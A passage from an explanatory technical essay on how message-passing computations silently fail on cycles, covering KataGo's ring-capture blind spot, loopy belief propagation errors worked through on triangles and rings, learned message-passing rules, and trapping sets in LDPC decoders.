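# Predicting when neural networks learn algorithms that silently fail on cyclic structure

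## Message passing, cycles and silent failure

In message passing, many simple units, each linked to a few others, repeatedly exchange information with their neighbours and update their own state. Many neural networks compute this way or similarly. On many tasks, message passing gives exact answers when the links form a tree but can give wrong ones when they form a loop. If loops are rare in the training data, a network can make this error with almost no effect on its average performance.

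The best-known suspected case of silent failure on cyclic structure comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that regularly beats KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, by capturing a huge ring of KataGo's stones that an amateur would save. The opponent itself loses to amateurs. Could message-passing theory have predicted such positions before anyone found them, and can it do so for other networks?

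### Graphs, rounds and unrolled trees

A graph is a set of nodes joined in pairs by links called edges. A cycle, or loop, is a path along distinct edges that returns to its starting node. A graph is connected if a path joins every two of its nodes, and a connected graph without a cycle is a tree. In a tree, any two nodes are joined by only one route that never doubles back. A cycle adds a second route between its nodes, and this extra route causes most of the problems with message passing.

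The computation runs in rounds. Jegelka (2022), in *Theory of Graph Neural Networks*, gives the standard form for graph neural networks, which take a graph as their input. Every node v starts with a state h(v, 0) that holds its own data. In round t it combines the states of its neighbours into a message m and computes a new state:

m(v, t) = combine { h(u, t − 1) for every neighbour u of v }

h(v, t) = update ( h(v, t − 1), m(v, t) )

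All nodes apply the same two functions, and training sets the parameters of both. The combining function, commonly a sum, average, minimum or maximum, ignores the order of the neighbours. Each round is one layer of the network, and after t rounds a node's state depends only on nodes within t steps of it. The convolutional networks in Go programs work similarly, with each layer carrying information from a point on the board to the points next to it. However, each layer has its own weights and treats neighbours in different directions differently, and KataGo adds a pooling step that summarises the whole board.

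The information that can reach a node in this way forms its unrolled tree. The node is at the root, its neighbours are one level down, their neighbours are below them, and so on for as many levels as there are rounds. A node appears again each time a walk returns to it. *Random Search Neural Networks for Efficient and Expressive Graph Learning* (2025) gives an equivalent description, in which every path from a leaf to the root is a walk through the graph that ends at the chosen node. Two nodes with the same data and the same unrolled tree always end in the same state, whatever the two functions are. Unless the input includes names for the nodes, the tree doesn't show which entries are copies of the same node.

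Rings show how much this hides. Krebs and Verbitsky (2014), in *Universal covers, color refinement, and two-variable counting logic*, give the example of a ring of three nodes and a ring of six, which both unroll into the same endless line. They credit the computer scientist Dana Angluin with the observation that anonymous processors, however powerful, cannot tell such a pair apart by exchanging messages. (Their tree leaves out walks that turn straight back on themselves. It separates exactly the same nodes as the full version.)

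### Twelve stones in a line and in a ring

In Go, a liberty is an empty point next to a connected group of stones, and a player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The number of liberties therefore matters, but in a long group no single stone touches them all. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested on the forum LessWrong that a convolutional network might count them by passing running totals along the group in each direction.

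In a line of twelve stones, each with one liberty that no other stone touches, the correct count is 12. In every round, each stone sends west the last total it received from the east, plus one for its own liberty, and does the same in the other direction. Its estimate for the group is the sum of the totals from both directions, plus one. For example, the fourth stone from the west end eventually receives 8 from the east and 3 from the west, and 8 + 3 + 1 = 12. The end stones receive nothing from outside the line, so the totals stop growing. After eleven rounds every stone's estimate is 12, and further rounds do not change it.

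If we join the ends of the line to form a ring, every stone has a neighbour on both sides, and the totals no longer stop growing. After r rounds, each stone has received r from each side, so its estimate is 2r + 1. After twelve rounds, the estimate is 25.

| Rounds | End stone of the line | Sixth stone of the line | Any stone of the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| 6 | 7 | 12 | 13 |
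| 11 | 12 | 12 | 23 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 25 |

The eleven other liberties have each arrived twice, once from each direction, which makes 22. The stone's own liberty has been counted three times, once at the start and once from each direction, which brings the total to 25. This is double counting, which means treating one piece of information as several because it arrived by several routes.

For the first five rounds, the ring and the middle of the line give the same numbers because their unrolled trees are identical to that depth. The error enters in round six, when information about the liberty on the far side of the ring arrives from both directions at once. After twelve rounds, a stone in the ring has the same state as the middle stone in a line of 25, and 25 would be the correct count for that line. The procedure counts the stones in the unrolled tree correctly, but that tree has more stones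 than the board.

The failure depends on addition as well as on the ring. Suppose the stones are numbered 1 to 12, and each passes on the smallest number it has received so far. After six rounds every stone in the ring holds 1, and receiving the 1 again changes nothing, since the minimum of 1 and 1 is 1. Repeats also don't affect a logical OR, which would determine whether the group has any liberties. Operations that merge messages in this way, so that repeats change nothing, are called idempotent. *A Survey of Distributed Data Aggregation Algorithms* (Jesus, Baquero and Almeida, 2011) illustrates the contrast with the list 1, 3, 1, 2, 4, 5, 4, 5. Removing the repeats leaves the minimum at 1 but reduces the number of entries from eight to five.

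Double counting is also a problem in sensor networks. In *Synopsis diffusion for robust aggregation in sensor networks*, Nath, Gibbons, Seshan and Anderson (2004) explain that earlier systems routed readings along a tree partly to avoid counting them twice, but this made the systems vulnerable to sensor and link failures. Their method uses summaries that stay the same when a reading is added more than once, so readings can safely travel by several routes.

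Liberties are an intermediate case. Repeats do not change the number of distinct liberties, just as they do not change a minimum, but Jesus and colleagues point out that no idempotent merging of partial counts can produce a count of distinct items. If seven distinct liberties lie one way and eight the other, those two numbers do not show how many liberties are in both groups. Stones would have to pass on lists of liberties instead of counts. Merging these lists is idempotent, and in the ring it gives 12. However, a full list for a 19 × 19 board has 361 yes-or-no entries, while a running total is one number. Wu expects a correct method to take up more of the network's capacity and to be harder to learn.

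### Cannot represent, or does not learn

A network may fail on a cycle because no setting of its weights gives the right answer. Every stone in the ring of twelve has the same unrolled tree as every stone in a ring of twenty-four, so no anonymous message-passing network, however well trained, can output 12 at every stone in the first ring and 24 at every stone in the second. A proven limit of this kind is called an expressivity bound. For standard graph networks, the bound comes from colour refinement, which repeatedly relabels nodes by their neighbours' labels. Jegelka lists the length of the shortest cycle and the total number of cycles among the properties that these networks cannot compute.

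The bound assumes that nodes are anonymous. Jegelka also reports that once every node has a unique identifier, message passing can in principle compute anything a computer can, given enough rounds to cross the graph and no limit on the size of the states. A network that reads a Go board is not strictly anonymous, because it distinguishes directions and can detect the edge of the board, so the theorem about rings does not show that it must fail. If it still miscounts, the more likely reason is that suitable weights exist but training found a simpler solution.

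Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, measured such a gap on textbook graph algorithms. They set the weights of a graph network by hand so that it computed Bellman-Ford, a standard shortest-path algorithm, exactly. With small changes to the architecture, about 500 parameters were enough. Networks trained on examples reached about 99% accuracy on graphs of the sizes they had trained on, but averaged only 86.6% on a test of generalisation to larger graphs. Even where the trained networks did well, their internal steps resembled the textbook algorithm only at the start of a run. The experiment varied the size of the graphs but not their cycles, so it supports the general point that training can miss an available solution but provides little evidence about cycles in particular.

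The two causes allow different kinds of prediction. If a bound shows that the network must give two inputs the same output, and their right answers differ, the network will get at least one wrong however much data it is trained on. A failure to learn depends on the training data, and enough of the right examples may remove it.

### What a prediction of failure needs

Low training error does not determine how a network behaves on other inputs. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes this as a selection problem: several algorithms fit the training data equally well, and training selects one of them, but we cannot see which. To predict a failure, we therefore have to guess the learned algorithm, identify the inputs on which it would give wrong outputs, and have some reason to think those inputs were too rare in training to correct the error.

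For the stones, the guess is that the network adds running totals from both sides, which gives the wrong answer for groups that close into a ring. Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt arise in fewer than 0.1% of games, so a method that handles them would improve training results very little. Wu expects no trouble with small rings around a single empty point, because they turn up constantly and a few layers are enough to recognise them. An opponent who chooses the position can make the rare large rings appear in every game.

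In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) ran a similarly structured experiment with strings of brackets. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to accept or reject strings. Two rules fit every training string. The counting rule accepts a string with as many closing as opening brackets, and the nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before it has opened. Strings that separate the rules, such as a closing bracket followed by an opening one, never occurred in training. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but on the separating strings they fell into clusters, some following the counting rule and others the nesting rule. Networks with a single layer never learned the nesting rule. In deeper networks, the internal attention patterns on familiar strings usually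 predicted which rule the network would follow on the separating strings.

So the learned rule can leave traces before any input exposes it. But the experiment also found a rule that a search among well-fitting algorithms would have missed. A few one-layer networks judged the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. That rule gets half of the negative training examples wrong, so these networks cannot have been relying on it in training, yet they followed it on the unfamiliar strings. Guesses about an algorithm are also subject to a problem that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes for explanations of networks in general, which is that several incompatible explanations can fit everything observed so far and diverge on new data.

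### Silent failure, and prediction as opposed to explanation

A failure is silent when a wrong answer comes with no sign of trouble, such as lowered confidence. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, use the term for a wrong prediction with a high confidence score. They compared nine confidence scores on four kinds of medical image, and none reliably prevented silent failures. They also note that a perfectly calibrated classifier, whose stated confidence matches how often it is correct, can still produce many silent failures. KataGo's loss of the ring is silent in this sense. Wang and colleagues found that the program typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

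Asking again does not help much when the error is systematic, because repeated runs, and even different models, can make the same mistake. In the ring, all twelve stones give 25, just as all twelve give 12 in the line. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found a similar pattern in AI agents that repair software. When an agent failed silently on a task, its wrong fixes were nearly identical from run to run, and the tasks on which GPT-5 and Llama 4 failed silently overlapped heavily.

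A theory predicts a failure only if it can be used to identify the failing inputs before anyone runs the network on them. It must also be more specific than the claim that unusual inputs are risky, which requires no knowledge of message passing. If the network double-counts, it will overestimate the liberties of a large ring of stones, and the error will disappear when the ring is broken at one point. The closed and broken rings are a minimal pair, meaning that they differ only in the feature under test. Both are unusual positions, so if the network fails only on the closed ring, unfamiliarity alone is a poor explanation. The exact figure of 25 is a weaker test, because a trained network could double-count without producing that figure if it capped its totals or stopped passing them on after a few layers.

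Wu proposed the running-totals explanation after the attack on KataGo had succeeded, and stated more than 70% confidence that it was qualitatively right. The explanation therefore can't count as a prediction of that attack, however well it fits. It can still be tested as a prediction on positions and networks that nobody had examined when Wu proposed it.

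## Belief propagation on graphs with loops

The explanation of KataGo's error depends on a guess about what the network computes. We don't have to guess how belief propagation, a message-passing algorithm for computing probabilities, works, because its rules are published. It is exact on trees and approximate on graphs with loops. For small graphs, we can calculate the errors by hand and see how well the shape of the graph predicts them.

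The computer scientist Judea Pearl described belief propagation in 1986 for networks of uncertain quantities that depend on one another, such as diseases and symptoms. Equivalent methods appeared independently in coding theory, signal processing and physics, according to *Constructing Free Energy Approximations and Generalized Belief Propagation Algorithms* (Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss, 2004).

### Messages and beliefs

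Each node i stands for an unknown quantity x(i). A function e(i) gives a weight to each possible value of x(i), according to the evidence about that node alone. For each edge between nodes i and j, a function c(i, j) gives a weight to each pair of values of x(i) and x(j). The probability of a complete set of values is proportional to the product of the weights given to those values and pairs.

To find the probability of a single value at a single node, we could add up the weights of every combination that contains it, but n two-valued nodes have 2ⁿ combinations. Belief propagation replaces this sum with local ones. In the form used by Weiss and Freeman (1999), in *Correctness of belief propagation in Gaussian graphical models of arbitrary topology*, node i sends its neighbour j a message with one number for each possible value of x(j):

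m(i → j) = sum over the values of x(i) of [ e(i) × c(i, j) × the product of m(k → i) for every neighbour k of i except j ]

The belief at node i, which is the algorithm's estimate of the probabilities there, combines everything that has arrived:

b(i) = e(i) × the product of m(k → i) for every neighbour k of i, rescaled to add up to 1

All messages start out uniform, and the nodes update them in rounds until the messages stop changing. The method is also called the sum-product algorithm because each update uses sums and products.

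The "except j" condition prevents double counting on a tree. Suppose A and B are the only nodes, A has evidence of 3:1 for one of two values, B has no evidence, and the edge gives equal values three times as much weight as unequal ones. B's message to A should then be neutral, and A's belief in the favoured value should stay at 0.75. If B included A's own message in its reply, A would receive odds of 9:7 for the same value, and its belief would rise to 0.79.

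On a tree, leaving out the recipient's message is enough to stop a node's evidence from coming back to it. Cutting the edge between i and j splits the tree into two parts, so i's message to j contains only evidence from i's side, and messages that reach a node from different neighbours share no evidence. In a loop, the two ends of a cut edge are still connected, so evidence that leaves A through one neighbour can come back through another. The rule does not exclude this evidence because it arrives on a different edge.

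### A triangle with evidence at one node

Let A, B and C form a triangle, and let each take the value + or −. The evidence at A favours + by 3:1, and B and C have no evidence. Each edge gives weight r to equal values and weight 1 to unequal ones. Swapping + and − at all three nodes leaves every edge weight unchanged, so the edges alone do not favour either value at A. The true probability of + at A is therefore 0.75 for any r.

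With two values, a message reduces to one number, the odds of + against −. If a node has odds o from everything except the recipient, the message equation becomes

odds sent = (r × o + 1) / (o + r)

For r = 3, A sends odds of 1.67 to B, B passes on 1.29 to C, and C returns 1.13 to A. The same happens in the other direction. A multiplies its own odds of 3 by both returning messages and gets 3.85, a probability of 0.79. A then sends each neighbour its own odds multiplied by the message from the other neighbour. These odds are larger than the 3 it first sent out, so the returning messages rise to 1.146 on the second trip and 1.147 on the third.

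To find where this ends, we can treat the three edges of the loop as a single edge. Multiplying the table of edge weights by itself three times gives 36 for equal values and 28 for unequal ones, so the whole loop acts like one edge with a ratio R = 36/28 = 9/7. Once the messages have settled, the odds q that return to A must satisfy

q = (R × 3q + 1) / (3q + R), so 3q² − 2Rq − 1 = 0 and q = (R + √(R² + 3)) / 3

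With R = 9/7, q is 1.148. The final odds at A are 3q² = 3.95, and the belief is 0.798. With edges that favour agreement by 19:1, R is 6.38, q is 4.33 and the belief is 0.983. If we remove any one edge, no evidence can return to A, so q is 1 and the belief is exactly 0.75. The triangle and the broken triangle form a minimal pair because the correct answer at A is the same for both.

The same formula covers longer rings and rings in which one edge favours unequal values. The true probability at A is 0.75 throughout this table.

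| Graph | Belief at A, edges 3:1 | Belief at A, edges 19:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle with one edge removed | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Triangle | 0.798 | 0.983 |
| Ring of 6 | 0.756 | 0.942 |
| Ring of 12 | 0.750 | 0.859 |
| Triangle with one edge favouring unequal values | 0.705 | 0.545 |

Every edge weakens the evidence that passes through it, so a long loop of 3:1 edges causes almost no error. Strong edges weaken it much less, so a ring of twelve 19:1 edges still causes a large error. If the edges required equal values, the evidence would return at full strength, and A would have counted it 2k + 1 times after k trips round the loop. The running totals of liberties in a ring of stones grow in the same way, because addition doesn't weaken the counts being passed around.

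In the last row, A's evidence comes back reversed and counts against itself, so A becomes less confident than it should be. We can therefore predict from the signs of a loop's edges whether it will cause overconfidence or underconfidence.

### Wrong confidence and wrong decisions

Pearl predicted this problem from the algorithm alone. In a 1988 passage that Weiss and Freeman quote, he wrote that on a graph with loops the messages might circulate indefinitely, and that when they did settle, the result would not represent the true probabilities. The triangle confirms this, but his prediction did not cover how useful the wrong beliefs would be. In the 1990s, engineers got excellent results from turbo codes, a method of correcting errors in transmitted data, and researchers later showed that the decoder was running belief propagation on a graph with loops.

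Weiss (1997), in *Belief Propagation and Revision in Networks with Loops*, set out to explain this success using the unrolled tree. After any number of rounds, the belief at a node of the loopy graph is the exact answer for that node's unrolled tree, in which the evidence is copied along with the nodes. The triangle unrolls into a long chain with 3:1 evidence at every third node, and 0.798 is the right answer for the middle of that chain. The algorithm therefore solves a different problem correctly, and its usefulness depends on how similar the two problems are.

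For a graph with one loop, the unrolled graph and the original have a lot in common, because unrolling repeats all the evidence and all the edges of the loop about equally often. If we take the logarithm of the weights and add them up, each possible set of values gets a score, and repeating every term k times doesn't change which set scores highest. Max-product is a variant of belief propagation that replaces the sum in the message equation with a maximum and looks for the most probable set of values. Weiss used the repetition argument to prove that if max-product converges on a graph with a single loop, its answer is correct, regardless of the length of the loop or the number of values per node.

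The ordinary sum-product beliefs are numerically wrong, but for two-valued nodes on a single loop Weiss derived the exact error. Let b be the belief and s the factor by which the remaining change in the messages shrinks with each trip round the loop. Then

true probability = (b + s × (1 − b)) / (1 + s)

In the triangle, s is 0.088 for 3:1 edges and 0.317 for 19:1 edges, and in both cases the formula corrects the belief to 0.75. Since s lies between −1 and 1, the true probability is on the same side of 0.5 as the belief. A node in the loop can also measure s from its own incoming messages and correct its belief without information about the rest of the graph. When variables have more than two values, the guarantee no longer holds and the simple correction no longer works, but errors remain small when convergence is fast. Slow convergence is therefore a warning to anyone who monitors the messages,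 so the failure is not completely silent, although the final belief of 0.983 alone gives no sign of it.

The error can reverse a decision at a node outside the loop. Suppose we attach a fourth node D to A in the 19:1 triangle, using another 19:1 edge, and give D evidence of 3:1 for −. The true probability of + at D is 0.47, because D's own evidence narrowly outweighs the evidence from A, which the edge between them weakens. Belief propagation gives 0.60 because the loop amplifies A's evidence but not D's. Removing any edge of the triangle restores the correct 0.47. Weiss found the same kind of reversal in a simulated seven-node network, where belief propagation put a node attached to a loop on the wrong side of 0.5.

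Weiss and Freeman later proved a similar result for graphs with any number of loops, provided that the quantities follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Each node then has a mean, which is its best estimate, and a variance, which measures the uncertainty. If belief propagation converges, every mean is exactly right, but the variances are generally wrong. The true variance at a node is a sum of correlations between the root of the unrolled tree and all the copies of that node, and belief propagation includes only the first term. In their simulation on a 25 × 25 grid with observations at about a fifth of the nodes, the means were correct to machine precision, but the variances were too small, with a median error of 0.018 compared with an average true variance of 0.322. Nodes that converged more slowly had larger variance errors.

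In the Gaussian case, a test of the best estimates alone would therefore find no errors, however many loops the graph had. Failures on loops may show up only when someone checks the stated uncertainty, or when a later step weighs an overconfident belief against other evidence, as happened at D.

### When loops do little harm

It would be convenient if convergence guaranteed accuracy, but the triangle rules this out. Mooij and Kappen, in *Sufficient conditions for convergence of the Sum-Product Algorithm*, give conditions under which the messages must settle on a single solution, whatever their starting values. For two-valued nodes, one of their conditions is easy to check by hand. For an edge that favours equal or unequal values by r:1, define its strength as

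w = (r − 1) / (r + 1)

The strength of an edge is 0.5 at 3:1 and 0.9 at 19:1. Belief propagation is certain to converge if, at every node, the number of neighbours minus one, multiplied by the strength of the node's strongest edge, is less than 1. Every node in a ring has two neighbours, so edges with any finite ratio meet this condition. Belief propagation therefore always converges on the triangle, but at 19:1 the resulting belief is wrong by 0.23.

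The condition is stricter where loops share nodes. On a grid where nodes have up to four neighbours, it guarantees convergence only for edges weaker than 2:1. If we add a fourth node to the triangle and join it to the other three, every node has three neighbours and the limit is 3:1. When edges are stronger than this limit, very weak evidence can produce near-certainty. Suppose A has evidence of only 51:49 and all edges are 19:1. The true probability at A is 0.51. Belief propagation gives about 0.56 on the triangle, but more than 0.999 on the four-node graph.

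A result by Yedidia and colleagues helps to explain such cases. In statistical physics, the free energy is a quantity that is lowest when a set of probabilities is the correct one. Computing it exactly is as hard as the original problem, so the physicist Hans Bethe introduced an approximation that needs only the beliefs about single nodes and about pairs joined by an edge:

F = sum over edges of [ Σ b(i, j) log ( b(i, j) / (e(i) c(i, j) e(j)) ) ] − sum over nodes of [ (d(i) − 1) × Σ b(i) log ( b(i) / e(i) ) ]

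Here d(i) is the number of neighbours of node i, and each Σ sums over the possible values. The first part counts each node once per edge, and the second part removes the extra copies. This correction is exact on a tree, but on a graph with loops it leaves out the dependence that the loops create. Yedidia and colleagues showed that belief propagation can only converge where the Bethe free energy is stationary, meaning that small changes in the beliefs do not raise or lower it to first order. On the graph of four fully connected nodes, the Bethe free energy has two minima when strong edges favour agreement and the evidence is weak. Every node leans towards + in one minimum and towards − in the other, and a small amount of evidence determines which one the algorithm reaches.

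The approximation is also weak because it checks beliefs only for agreement between neighbours. In a triangle, each of the three pairwise beliefs could assign probability 1 to its two nodes differing, with + and − equally likely at each node. Every pair of beliefs agrees about the node they share, but three two-valued nodes can't all differ from each other, so no joint probability distribution matches all three beliefs.

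From these results we can list the conditions under which loops should do little damage. The edges are weak, or the loops are long enough to weaken whatever goes round them. Some node in each loop has a value that is known for certain, which blocks the circulation. Or the user needs only the best estimate, and the graph has one loop or the quantities are Gaussian. Conversely, we should look for large errors where strong edges form short loops, especially loops that overlap. (In error-correcting codes, the small structures where decoding tends to get stuck are called trapping sets.)

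### Correcting for loops, and what it costs

An algorithm can treat a short loop as a unit. Yedidia and colleagues developed generalised belief propagation, in which groups of nodes, rather than single nodes, exchange messages, and the calculation within each group accounts for the loops inside it. In the triangle, a single group of three nodes has eight combinations of values, and adding up their weights gives exactly 0.75. Larger groups generally improve accuracy but require more computation, and Yedidia and colleagues left open how best to choose the groups.

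Kirkley, Cantwell and Newman (2020) found a way to choose the groups automatically. Each node's neighbourhood contains its neighbours and any paths between them that avoid the node itself, up to a length set by r. The method sums over the combinations of values in this neighbourhood and passes messages only for the rest of the graph. The answers are exact if every loop through a node fits inside that node's neighbourhood, and approximate otherwise.

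The running time grows exponentially with the size of the neighbourhood. Twenty two-valued nodes have about a million combinations and thirty have about a billion. Hack (2025), in *Belief propagation for networks with loops*, notes that on a tree the method has no advantage over ordinary belief propagation but can still be slow, because a node with many neighbours has a large neighbourhood. Hack's version divides the graph into smaller blocks that overlap in at most one node. When all loops are short, it remains exact, and Hack proves that no algorithm in a broad class of similar exact methods takes less time. It is still approximate when the graph has long loops.

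These methods originally applied only to networks in which every dependence joins two nodes. *Belief propagation for general graphical models with loops* (Hack, Mendl and Paler, 2024) extended them to dependences among larger sets of nodes, partly for decoding quantum error-correcting codes. *Extended Neighborhood Message Passing for Inference in Loopy Factor Graphs* (Yang, Wang and Lan, 2026) also includes continuous quantities. When its neighbourhoods are large enough to capture all the effects of the loops, the Gaussian variances are exact as well as the means. On models of power grids, accuracy generally improved as the neighbourhoods grew, and the answers became exact for several of the grids.

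The graph determines where such a correction is needed, which is useful for predicting failures because short loops can be found without data about past errors. However, a search based on loop length alone would miss the ring of twelve 19:1 edges, so it should also consider edge strength.

### Networks that learn belief propagation

The calculations so far apply to a hand-written algorithm, but they would also apply to a neural network that had learned the same algorithm from data. On small trees at least, networks can learn to reproduce the algorithm's answers. In *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, Coppola (2026) trained a small transformer with about 5,000 parameters on 18,000 randomly generated graphs, each with two variables and one dependence between them. On 2,000 new graphs of the same kind, its probabilities differed from the exact ones by an average of 0.00075. A graph with two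 variables has no loops and needs only one round of messages, so the experiment doesn't show how the network would behave when evidence can return to its source. Matching outputs also don't prove that the network uses the same internal steps, as Coppola acknowledges for the standard type of transformer used here.

Coppola also gives a computer-checked proof of a much broader theorem, that every transformer using the sigmoid activation function performs a weighted form of belief propagation on some graph, with one round per layer. This holds even if the weights are random, because the theorem constructs the graph from the weights to make the two computations coincide. It does not show that the graph matches the structure of the task, so we can't use it to find the loops on which a particular transformer will fail. The theorem's message passing is also simpler than the sum-product rule. Each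 node combines the current beliefs of its neighbours, and no step removes what the node itself contributed to them.

Coppola ran belief propagation itself, without a trained transformer, in 500 trials on five small graphs with one or two loops. Every run converged, and the average error was 0.0021 on triangles and at most 0.0036 on any type of graph. But the trials used random weights between 0.1 and 1, which rarely produce strong edges. A typical edge favours equal or unequal values by a little under 2:1, and the most extreme by only 10:1. The error on the 19:1 triangle is more than a hundred times Coppola's average for triangles. Harmful cases almost never occur with these random weights, so a network that had learned belief propagation perfectly would pass the same test and still fail on the 19:1 triangle.

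Other researchers have trained networks directly on graphs with loops. In *Local Message Passing on Frustrated Systems*, Schmid, Brenk and Schmalen kept the overall structure of belief propagation but replaced part of the message equation with a very small neural network, the same one at every edge and in every round. They describe this as a special case of an earlier graph network by Yoon and colleagues, which passed longer vectors between nodes and had separate trained components for updating states and reading out answers.

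They tested it on a graph of four fully connected nodes, with random evidence and random edge strengths of up to about 55:1 in either direction. The table shows the average distance between the beliefs and the true probabilities over 100,000 such graphs, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. All the message-passing methods ran for ten rounds.

| Method | Average divergence | Standard deviation |
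|---|---|---|
| Belief propagation | 0.087 | 0.265 |
| Belief propagation with partial updates | 0.035 | 0.113 |
| Direct minimisation of the Bethe free energy | 0.044 | 0.094 |
| Learned rule that leaves out the recipient's message | 0.040 | 0.068 |
| Learned rule that includes the recipient's message | 0.014 | 0.023 |

Part of the improvement comes from better convergence. Mixing each new message with a little of the previous one, which does not change the algorithm's fixed points, is enough to remove more than half of the average error. But the best learned rule also does much better than direct minimisation of the Bethe free energy, so it seems to compensate for some of the error in that approximation. The standard deviation falls too, which indicates that the learned rule makes fewer very large errors.

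The learned rules differ from belief propagation in ways that fit the theory. The version that leaves out the recipient's message handles weak messages much as the standard rule does but heavily reduces very strong ones, which limits how far evidence can amplify itself. The best version includes the recipient's message. Schmid and colleagues argue that excluding it no longer achieves its purpose on a loop, since evidence returns by other routes anyway, while including it helps keep neighbouring beliefs consistent.

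More recently, in *Equivariant Neural Belief Propagation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) applied learned messages to larger systems. They estimated the positions of robots moving in formation, a problem whose graphs have many loops. Ordinary belief propagation diverged with 15 or more robots, while their learned version converged and almost entirely avoided collisions. This is evidence that training can stabilise message passing on graphs with loops, but collision rates don't measure whether the stated probabilities are correct.

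### Loops in the training data

These results suggest that a network can learn to handle loops if its training data contains enough of them. But no amount of training removes the expressivity bound on anonymous nodes. A ring of nine nodes joined by 19:1 edges, with evidence of 3:1 for + at every third node, unrolls into the same endless chain as the 19:1 triangle. The network must therefore give the same answer for A in the triangle and for the matching nodes in the ring. The true probability is 0.75 in the triangle and 0.95 in the ring, so the network will be wrong by at least 0.10 on one of the two, whatever its weights.

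Training on triangles would push the network's answer towards 0.75, and training on large rings or long chains would push it towards the higher figure. If the data contained both, the answer would fall between the two, weighted towards the more common case. If triangles with strong edges were very rare, we should expect an answer close to belief propagation's, with an error on the triangle that we can calculate before running the network. This prediction assumes that the network fits its common cases well, but doesn't require us to know the learned algorithm in detail.

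A network trained only on loops could also fail on trees. A rule that discounts returning evidence in a triangle would apply the same discount to a long chain, where evidence that looks identical comes from separate sources. Schmid and colleagues tested their rule only on graphs with four nodes, so their results don't show how it performs on trees or long rings. The obvious experiment is to train one network on trees and another on a mixture of trees and loops, then test both on matched pairs such as the triangle and the ring of nine.

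Unique identifiers would remove the bound, but the training data would still have to reward the network for tracking where each piece of evidence came from. A few loops with weak edges would provide almost no such reward, since ordinary belief propagation is already nearly correct on them. The training data needs loops that are short enough, with edges strong enough, for double counting to change the answer.

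## Decoding failures located from cycles in error-correcting codes

Engineers who design error-correcting codes sometimes need to find failures that occur less than once in a billion messages. Their decoders run belief propagation on graphs with many loops, and the engineers use groups of overlapping loops to decide where to look for these failures.

### Bits, checks and the error floor

An encoder adds extra bits to a message before transmission so that certain groups of bits each contain an even number of 1s. The requirement on each group is called a parity check. In a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code, every check covers only a few bits and every bit belongs to only a few checks. Robert Gallager published the first such codes in 1962, and Wi-Fi, 5G and satellite television now use them.

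The bits and the checks are the nodes of a graph, and an edge joins each bit to each check that covers it. The receiver gets a noisy signal, which provides some evidence about each bit. Decoders usually express this evidence as the logarithm of the odds, so they add messages where the earlier formulas multiplied them. A common simplified form of belief propagation, called min-sum, has two rules:

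message from bit to check = the bit's own evidence + the messages from its other checks

message from check to bit = the smallest of the messages from its other bits, ignoring signs, and then made negative if an odd number of those messages were negative

The decoder repeats these steps until the bits satisfy every check or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. All good codes of practical length have loops in their graphs, so even full belief propagation is only approximate.

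As the signal improves, the failure rate drops steeply at first, then much more slowly. Engineers call the region of slower decline the error floor. It matters in applications such as data storage, which need extremely low failure rates, but it is hard to measure. *Error Floor Approximation for LDPC Codes in the AWGN Channel* (Butler and Siegel, 2012) puts the lowest failure rate that ordinary computer simulation can measure at about one in 100 million messages, and the lowest for dedicated hardware at about one in 10 billion.

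### A trapping set of four bits

Most failures in the error floor come from trapping sets, which are small groups of bits whose wrong estimates reinforce one another. Engineers label a trapping set (a, b), where a is the number of wrong bits and b is the number of checks that fail when only those bits are wrong.

Suppose every bit belongs to three checks, and consider four bits A, B, C and D. Five checks each cover two of them: A and B, A and C, B and C, B and D, and C and D. These checks also cover bits outside the group. A and D each belong to one more check, whose other bits are all outside the group. The group contains two short loops, one through A, B and C and one through B, C and D, and both pass through the check that B and C share.

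If all four bits are wrong, each shared check covers two wrong bits, an even number, so it is satisfied. Only the outside checks of A and D fail, so the four bits form a (4, 2) trapping set.

Positive numbers favour the correct value. Suppose noise has given the four bits evidence of −2 each, while all other bits have +2. In the first round, A receives messages of −2 from each of the checks it shares with B and C, and +2 from its outside check. Its belief is −2 − 2 − 2 + 2 = −4. B receives −2 from all three of its checks, so its belief is −8. The beliefs of all four bits now favour the wrong value more strongly than they did at the start.

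The messages from the outside checks grow too, because the correct bits elsewhere also support one another. If we ignore longer routes through the rest of the graph, these messages are 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62 in the first five rounds. But hardware decoders usually limit message size, and many simulations do the same to avoid numerical problems. The table shows the beliefs with a limit of 8 and with no limit.

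| Round | A and D, limit of 8 | B and C, limit of 8 | A and D, no limit | B and C, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −8 | −4 | −8 |
| 2 | −8 | −12 | −8 | −12 |
| 3 | −10 | −12 | −8 | −12 |
| 4 | −10 | −12 | 8 | −4 |
| 5 | −10 | −12 | 48 | 36 |

With the limit, the messages stop changing after the third round and the decoder never recovers, because A receives −8 from two checks and can receive at most +8 from the third. Without the limit, the outside messages eventually become large enough to correct all four bits.

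Whether the decoder fails depends on how the bits are arranged as well as on the noise. With the same evidence and the same limit of 8, the decoder corrects four bits in one round if they share no checks. It needs two rounds if they form a chain, in which A shares a check with B, B with C, and C with D, and three if they form a single ring. The decoder gets stuck only on the group with two overlapping loops.

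These failures are usually not silent, because the receiver can tell from the two failed checks that the message is corrupted. The exception is a group with b = 0. Flipping all its bits produces another valid message, so the decoder can output the wrong message with no failed checks.

### From a known set to a failure rate

The first clear case was the Margulis code, which has 2,640 bits, each belonging to three checks. In 2003, David MacKay and Michael Postol reported an error floor in this code that started at about one failure per million messages. They traced it to small groups of bits that they called near-codewords, because changing those bits leaves nearly all the checks satisfied. Most important were the (12, 4) and (14, 4) near-codewords, in which changing 12 or 14 bits violates only four checks. The code contains 1,320 of each. MacKay and Postol found this explanation after simulations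 had already shown the floor.

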